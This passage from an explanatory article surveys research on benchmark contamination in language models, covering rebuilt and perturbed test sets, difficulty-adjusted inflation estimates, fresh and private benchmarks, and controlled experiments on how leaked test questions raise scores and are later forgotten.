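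Suppose a model solves 80% of the problems from each year between 2020 and 2024, but only 40% of those from 2025, with the same number of problems each year. Its average would be 73% on problems from 2020 onwards, 72% from 2021 onwards, and then 70%, 67%, 60% and 40% as the starting year moves to 2025. These averages would seem to show a gradual decline that speeds up, even though the model's score fell by 40 points in a single year. Separate scores for each year would be a better test of whether GPT-5.2 repeats GPT-4's pattern.

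### Rebuilding a benchmark from scratch

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem of dates by creating a new version of GSM8K, the grade-school math benchmark. The team, at the data company Scale AI, had people write new problems in the same style without help from any language model. The writers saw three GSM8K examples and had to match a given number of solution steps.

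The team began with 2,108 problems. It kept only those for which a second person, working independently, got the same answer, and then removed some to match the size of the answers in GSM8K. This left 1,205 problems, which it called GSM1k. It checked the match in three ways:

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
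- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new problems were no harder.
- Two language models from before GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both sets.

These checks make it unlikely that a lower score on GSM1k is due to harder questions. Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, especially those in the Phi and Mistral families. Models that gave a higher probability to the GSM8K questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorized those questions. But even Phi-2, whose score dropped by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems.

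OpenAI's GPT models showed little or no drop when the Scale AI team tested them between April and July 2024. This is some of the best evidence that memorized test questions did not greatly inflate their GSM8K scores. A small effect is still possible, because with two question sets of this size, the margin of error is nearly two points either way for a model that scores about 95%.

GSM1k doesn't show what produced the high scores. GPT-4 trained on part of GSM8K's training set, which would help it equally with new problems in the same style. The GSM1k team suspects that strong models learn to reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have trained on the old ones. It cites Mistral Large, the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop on GSM1k, because the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for just one of its models.

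### Changing the names, numbers and facts

Writing a thousand new questions is expensive, so other researchers alter existing ones. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a team at Apple turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. A model that had memorized the original answer would get most of the new versions wrong. Many open models lost several points, but GPT-4o scored about 95% on both the original and altered questions.

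The team also added a clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer, such as a remark that some of the fruit in a counting problem was smaller than average. GPT-4o's score fell to about 63%. This much larger drop is poor evidence of contamination, because the correct answer didn't change and a model that recited it would still get the question right. A more likely explanation is brittle reasoning, in which the model treats every number in a problem as relevant. A model could have this weakness without ever having seen GSM8K.

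In *CoreEval*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to stance detection, using the same SemEval dataset as Aiyappa and colleagues. They had a language model work recent events from a news database into the tweets while keeping the original labels. They did the same with four other datasets, including one for recognizing emotions.

GPT-3.5 and two other closed models lost an average of 5.4% across the five tasks, compared with 3.6% for the open models. Scores fell substantially on stance and emotion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the closed models may be more contaminated. Their other explanation is that opinions and emotions depend on context, so new events can change how people express them and make the tweets harder to judge.

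Errors in the rewritten stance tweets could also have lowered the scores. Reviewers considered 96% of a sample accurate, so a few labels may no longer have fitted the text. The closed models also generally started with higher scores than the open ones, so their scores had more room to fall. When the rewriting changes both the topic and the wording, a gap of this size is not enough to show that GPT-3.5 had trained on the SemEval labels.

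### Adjusting for difficulty with other models

If a new test is harder, other models should find it harder too. ConStat, a method that Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev published in 2024, uses this to estimate inflation. The tester gives a group of comparison models both the benchmark and a reference benchmark, and works out how scores on one usually relate to scores on the other. The estimate for the suspect model is then

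inflation = actual score on the benchmark − score predicted from the reference benchmark

Suppose models that score 60% on the reference benchmark usually score about 70% on the original. A model that scores 60% on the reference benchmark but 82% on the original is 12 points above the expected score. Repeating the calculation on random samples of the questions and comparison models shows whether chance could explain the excess.

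What a lower score shows depends on which questions are compared with the public benchmark. If the model scores lower on reworded versions of the same questions, that suggests it memorized the wording. If it scores lower on new questions of the same kind, that suggests it memorized particular questions. If it scores lower on a different benchmark for the same skill, that may mean only that developers tuned the model to one style of test.

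ConStat found strong signs of inflation in several open models, including some from the Mistral, Llama and Yi families. It needs no access to probabilities, so a tester could also run it on ChatGPT, but clean models for comparison are hard to find. If the comparison models had also trained on the benchmark, their inflated scores would raise the score predicted for ChatGPT, and any inflation in its actual score would seem smaller than it is. A model that is unusually good at the benchmark's subject for legitimate reasons could also appear contaminated.

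### Do fresh or hidden tests solve the problem?

Using new questions prevents models from seeing the exact wording in advance, at least for a while. White, Dooley and colleagues launched LiveBench in 2024 and regularly add questions based on recent math competitions, research papers and news articles. They first called it "contamination-free" and later changed this to "contamination-limited". The weaker term is more accurate, because a new competition problem may closely resemble an old one, and later models may have been trained on the questions.

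Updating a benchmark's questions frequently also makes progress harder to measure. If ChatGPT scores 70% in spring and 65% on a new set of questions in autumn, the model may have become worse or the new questions may be harder. Giving both sets to the same fixed version of the model would separate the two explanations, but the older set may have leaked in the meantime.

Even when a test is unpublished, testers still have to send its questions to the model. The Scale AI team initially kept GSM1k private and sent it to closed models through their APIs, believing that providers don't usually train on data received this way. The team also set aside a few unused problems in case that belief was wrong.

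#### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

A company may have access to a private test used to measure its own model. In November 2024, the research institute Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult math problems. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch AI didn't disclose this until December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. OpenAI had access to a large part of the collection, including solutions. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material, and that it was keeping some problems back for independent tests.

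In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public version of o3, and it scored about 10%. The drop doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the problems. The public model differed from the December one, OpenAI had probably let its version use more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems. But outsiders had to take OpenAI's word that it had kept to the agreement. It would have been more informative to compare the same model's scores, at the same settings, on the problems OpenAI could see and those it could not.

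#### What the saturation study measured

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) suggests that private benchmarks don't stay useful for longer than public ones. The study examined 60 benchmarks for saturation, which occurs when the best models score so similarly, close to the highest score yet achieved, that the benchmark can no longer distinguish them. It rated 29 of the 60 as highly saturated and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks.

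But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the true share of private benchmarks that are saturated could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The study also measured each benchmark's saturation at only one point in time, so it can't show that private benchmarks saturate as quickly as public ones.

The measure itself depends on an unusual choice. The group calculated

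saturation = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

A result near 1 means the top five models are almost indistinguishable. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, the group calculated the standard error as if each benchmark had only the square root of its number of questions. For example, if a benchmark has 900 questions and the best and fifth-best models score 90% and 85%, the standard error is based on 30 questions. This gives a saturation of 0.71, which the group classes as high. Using all 900 questions would give a result of almost zero.

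Akhtar and colleagues report that when they used the full number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in a similar order, but only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation class out of five. The claim that nearly half are saturated is therefore less reliable than the comparisons between types of benchmark.

Saturation can also come from real improvement. If several models learn to solve every problem on a test, their scores will converge whether the questions were public or private. Public and private tests could therefore show similar saturation even if the public ones were heavily contaminated and the private ones not at all. To test whether keeping questions private prevents inflated scores, researchers would have to write one set of questions, publish a random half, and compare later models' scores on the two halves.

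## How much does exposure raise a score?

Researchers have measured the effect of exposure by deliberately training models on test questions. Score gains ranged from zero to more than 50 percentage points, depending mainly on how often each question appeared in the training data, whether the answer appeared with it, the model's size, and how much other text the model was trained on afterwards.

### How deliberate contamination isolates a cause

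The basic experiment compares two models that are identical except that one trained on the test questions. Any difference between their scores, beyond chance, is due to exposure. A version that takes less compute uses only one model. Researchers add a random sample of the benchmark's questions to its training data, then compare its scores on those questions and on the rest. Because the sample is random, the added questions should on average be as hard as the others. OpenAI could not assume equal difficulty for the LSAT questions that its search flagged for GPT-4.

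Both versions measure the gain on leaked questions, which is *q* − *p* in the formula from the first section. Outsiders can't measure it for a finished commercial model, because they have no unexposed copy of the model and don't know which questions it trained on.

In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) ran what they believed was the first controlled experiment on how far language models exploit leaked data. They used models with only 110 million and 345 million parameters. They distinguished memorizing leaked data from exploiting it, which means using it to score better. For example, a model might memorize a film review and its label but not use the label when asked to judge the review.

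In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters on reworded test questions. It then scored about as well as GPT-4 on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, so models with equal scores on all three benchmarks may still differ in ability. But the model saw the questions during fine-tuning, a short round of extra training after pretraining, when there was little other text to dilute their effect. Later experiments put the test data into pretraining, where most accidental leaks probably happen.

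### Questions without answers

Aiyappa and colleagues regarded exposure to questions without labels as the smaller worry. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, found support for this in machine translation, where the question is a sentence and the label is its reference translation. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens, then resumed training from saved, partly trained copies with test material mixed in. Some copies got only the original sentences, some only the translations, and some both, in the same format as the test.

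The group measured the results in BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches the reference. Training on both sides raised the larger model's scores by up to 30 points and the smaller model's by about 9. Training on either side alone gave smaller and less consistent gains. To check whether the models had just become better translators, the group also tested them on the following year's sentences, which it had not leaked. The average gain was up to 26 points larger on the leaked test.

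Sentences and their translations helped less when they appeared as separate texts than as matched pairs, but still more than the translations alone. A benchmark can therefore leak usable answers even if it keeps its questions and labels in different files.

The models also needed some knowledge of the language to benefit from exposure. In Wolof, Yoruba and Acehnese, which the group had otherwise left out of the training data, the larger model scored below 2 BLEU even after training on 100 copies of the test. The group trained each model with one starting point and one order of the data, so it could not measure how much results vary between training runs.

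### More copies, larger models

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues measured how repeating test questions in the training data affects scores. They pretrained small models on web text with questions and correct answers from seven multiple-choice benchmarks mixed in at random, and held back 10,000 questions for comparison. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, with a margin of error of about one point.

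| Parameters | Held-back questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies added 6 points for the smallest model and about 16 for the two largest. In preliminary tests, a single copy often added only one or two points, within the margin of error.

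Tests that require a written solution can need far more copies in the training data before scores rise. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with solutions. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as models that had seen none. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped close to the maximum.

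In a multiple-choice test, a model only has to find the right option more likely than the others. To recite a solution, it has to get a long run of tokens right. If it gets each token right with probability *c*, then

chance of reciting a solution of *T* tokens = *c*^*T*

With *c* = 0.99, the chance is 37% for 100 tokens but only 2% for 400. This is a simplification, because *c* usually rises as a model gets further into a memorized text. But length had a similar effect when Schaeffer and colleagues made their largest model, trained on 316 copies, choose its words more randomly. Its accuracy fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400.

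Even one copy of the test data made the solutions more predictable to almost all the models than any amount of clean training would have, according to the group's extrapolation. Yet it barely changed their scores. This is memorization without exploitation, so a statistical test could correctly detect exposure that had no effect on the score.

### What later training erases

Bordt and colleagues also found that models forget leaked questions. They gave their smallest model up to 144 copies of some questions early in training, then continued with new web text. The common Chinchilla guideline for efficient training is 20 tokens of text per parameter. After five times that much new text, the model did no better on the leaked questions than on the others. When the group instead trained the model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, a trace of the leak remained, so new text seems important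 for forgetting.

The researchers then added four copies of each of four benchmarks to the training data of a larger open model, OLMo-7B. Its scores rose by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, leaving about two points. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the contamination experiment with 4 to 144 copies and again found significant forgetting.

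Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step. It also shrinks whatever the model learned from an earlier step. After *T* further steps, the share that remains is about

(1 − learning rate × decay setting)^*T*

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, about 5% of an update to the model's weights remains after 100,000 steps. The models in the experiments forgot faster than this. Using the same calculation, Bordt and colleagues estimate that Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first tenth of its training data by the end of training, though they could not test this directly on a model of that size.

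Kocyigit and colleagues also saw forgetting, but much of the gain remained. In German-to-English translation, an early burst of 100 copies raised the score by about 70 BLEU points, and this gain shrank to about 40 over the next 100,000 steps. Their larger model trained on about 41 tokens per parameter, twice the Chinchilla guideline, so it had much less new text in which to forget. The smaller model trained on the same text, so it had eight times as many tokens per parameter. This may explain part of the difference the group attributes to model size.

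Test data seen late in training usually has a more lasting effect on scores than test data seen early, but both groups found the largest effect when the copies were spread throughout training. A popular benchmark would probably reach a chatbot this way, through many web pages that turn up at different points in the training data.

### Reworded and similar questions

When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the MATH problems or changed the numbers, none of their contaminated models scored above 0.04%. The models were too small to solve competition problems, so they could only reproduce solutions they had memorized. Yang and colleagues used a much larger model, which could apply what it had learned from a reworded question to the original.

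Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, used tasks that skill could not help solve. Each task gave the model an arbitrary code and four possible values, with no clue to which value belonged to the code, so a model that had not seen the answer had a 25% chance of guessing it. For each model and type of task, Singh trained two adapters (small sets of extra weights), each on the answers to a different half of the tasks. Each training record appeared 32 times. Singh could then compare, on every task, an adapter that had seen the answer with one that had not.

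| Model | Type of task | Not exposed | Exposed | Gain in points (95% interval) | Gain on reworded tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Database queries | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 (2.8 to 3.7) | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 (5.7 to 8.7) | 7.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Database queries | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 (9.9 to 11.5) | 10.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 (3.0 to 5.6) | 4.1 |

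A model that remembered every answer would have gained 75 points. The actual gains match those of a model that remembered 4% to 14% of the answers and guessed the rest. They depend on Singh's settings, which applied the adapters at less than half strength. The intervals don't include variation between training runs, because Singh trained only one adapter for each half.

Rewording hardly reduced the gains. But the code, which ordinary exam questions don't have, stayed the same in every version, so the models could still use it to recall the answer.

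#### Training on similar problems

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues studied semantic duplicates, which are training examples that look different from a test question but teach the model how to solve it. They searched the open training data of the Olmo 3 model and found duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76% of the problems in a Codeforces test set. When they tried the 50-character search that OpenAI had used for GPT-4, it caught only 6.5% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones.

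The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on half of each of three benchmarks, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on both halves. The table shows accuracy in percent on the seen half, then the unseen half, with standard errors of 1.5 to 3.5 points. Where they tried several kinds of semantic duplicate, the table shows the kind that raised accuracy the most on the seen half.

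| Benchmark | Before | After exact copies | After semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning puzzles) | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 87.5 / 87.9 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 |
| MBPP (Python) | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 |

Exact copies of MBPP questions raised the score by 17 points on the seen half and only 2 on the unseen half, which is clear inflation. On MuSR, the gain was just as large on unseen questions as on seen ones, so by definition it was not inflation. The model had learned something that helped with MuSR puzzles in general, perhaps from Claude's worked solutions.

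Spiesberger and colleagues call this "shallow generalization", because the model did not improve on a related set of detective puzzles. But the model scored close to chance on those puzzles before and after, so they were a poor test of whether the skill carried over. The ZebraLogic results are also hard to interpret, because at least 49.5% of that test was already in Olmo's training data.

The group then tested a level of exposure it considered realistic, with four semantic duplicates of each leaked question among 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR questions than versions trained without the duplicates. The p-values ranged from below 0.001 to 0.037.

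That dose is probably too high for MuSR. The group derived the rate from MBPP, whose simple exercises have many natural duplicates, but found no duplicates of MuSR in the data it searched. It also leaked 125 questions at once, so MuSR-style puzzles made up 5% of the training examples.

### How the definition of overlap changes the estimate

Running these experiments on the largest models would be extremely expensive, so developers usually do what OpenAI did for GPT-4 and compare the score on the whole benchmark with the score on the questions not flagged for overlap with the training data. The difference is the estimated gain, and it depends heavily on what counts as overlap. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. A strict search flags 100 questions, 90 of which the model got right. Its score on the other 900 is 67.8%, so the estimated gain is 2.2 points. A looser search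 flags 500 questions, 400 of which the model got right. Its score on the rest is 60%, so the estimated gain is 10 points, although the model's answers are the same.

*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) compared four definitions of contamination on 13 benchmarks and seven open models. When only the longest matching passage in each question counted, 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark showed a significant gain, compared with 33 to 37 under the other three definitions.

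The estimated gain also depended on the minimum length of a match. For a Llama model with 65 billion parameters, the estimated gain on PIQA was at most about 4 points when a match had to be at least 10 tokens long, but 10 points or more with the group's best definition, which accepted matches of 8 tokens. For the same model, the group estimated gains of 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

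The group concludes that many developers have underestimated contamination. But its estimates may be too high, because it chose the cutoff that gave the strongest statistical signal for each model and benchmark. That choice could favor definitions of contamination that flag easy questions, which the model would have answered correctly anyway. The group acknowledges this risk and describes its results as correlations.

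### Why these figures don't transfer to ChatGPT

None of these experiments shows how much to subtract from ChatGPT's scores. The largest model that any group contaminated during pretraining had 8 billion parameters, and OpenAI doesn't publish the size of ChatGPT's models. Outsiders also don't know how many copies of a benchmark those models were trained on, whether the copies included answers, or when in training they appeared.

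A larger model tends to gain more from each copy of the test data, but training on more new text makes it forget more of that data. Without knowing how many parameters GPT-6 Astra has, nobody outside OpenAI can compare the amount of text it trained on with the amounts that caused forgetting in the experiments.

A model is also less likely to forget test data leaked during post-training, because less training follows. The small model that Wang and colleagues tested still benefited from leaked test data after further reinforcement learning. But strong models have less to gain from exposure. A model that would get 95% on unseen questions can gain at most five percentage points.

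### How inflation can reverse a ranking

Even a few points can change which model comes first. Suppose Model A scores 86% on a public benchmark and Model B scores 84%, and the benchmark has so many questions that chance plays no part. B never trained on any of them. A trained on a fifth of them and gained 15.6 points on those, as the 774-million-parameter model did from four copies. Then

inflation of A's score = 0.2 × 15.6 ≈ 3.1 points

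On equivalent unseen questions, A would score 82.9% and B 84%, so B is better at the task even though A is ahead in the published ranking.

If A had lost 87% of that gain in later training, as OLMo-7B did, its score would be inflated by only 0.4 points. Its published score of 86% would then correspond to 85.6% on unseen questions, and A really would be the better model.

The ranking reverses only if A's inflation exceeds B's by more than the two-point gap between their scores. If a fifth of the questions had leaked, exposure would have to add more than 10 points on those questions to reverse the ranking. If only a tenth had leaked, A would score at least 84.4% on unseen questions even if it had answered every leaked one from memory, so it would stay ahead of B.
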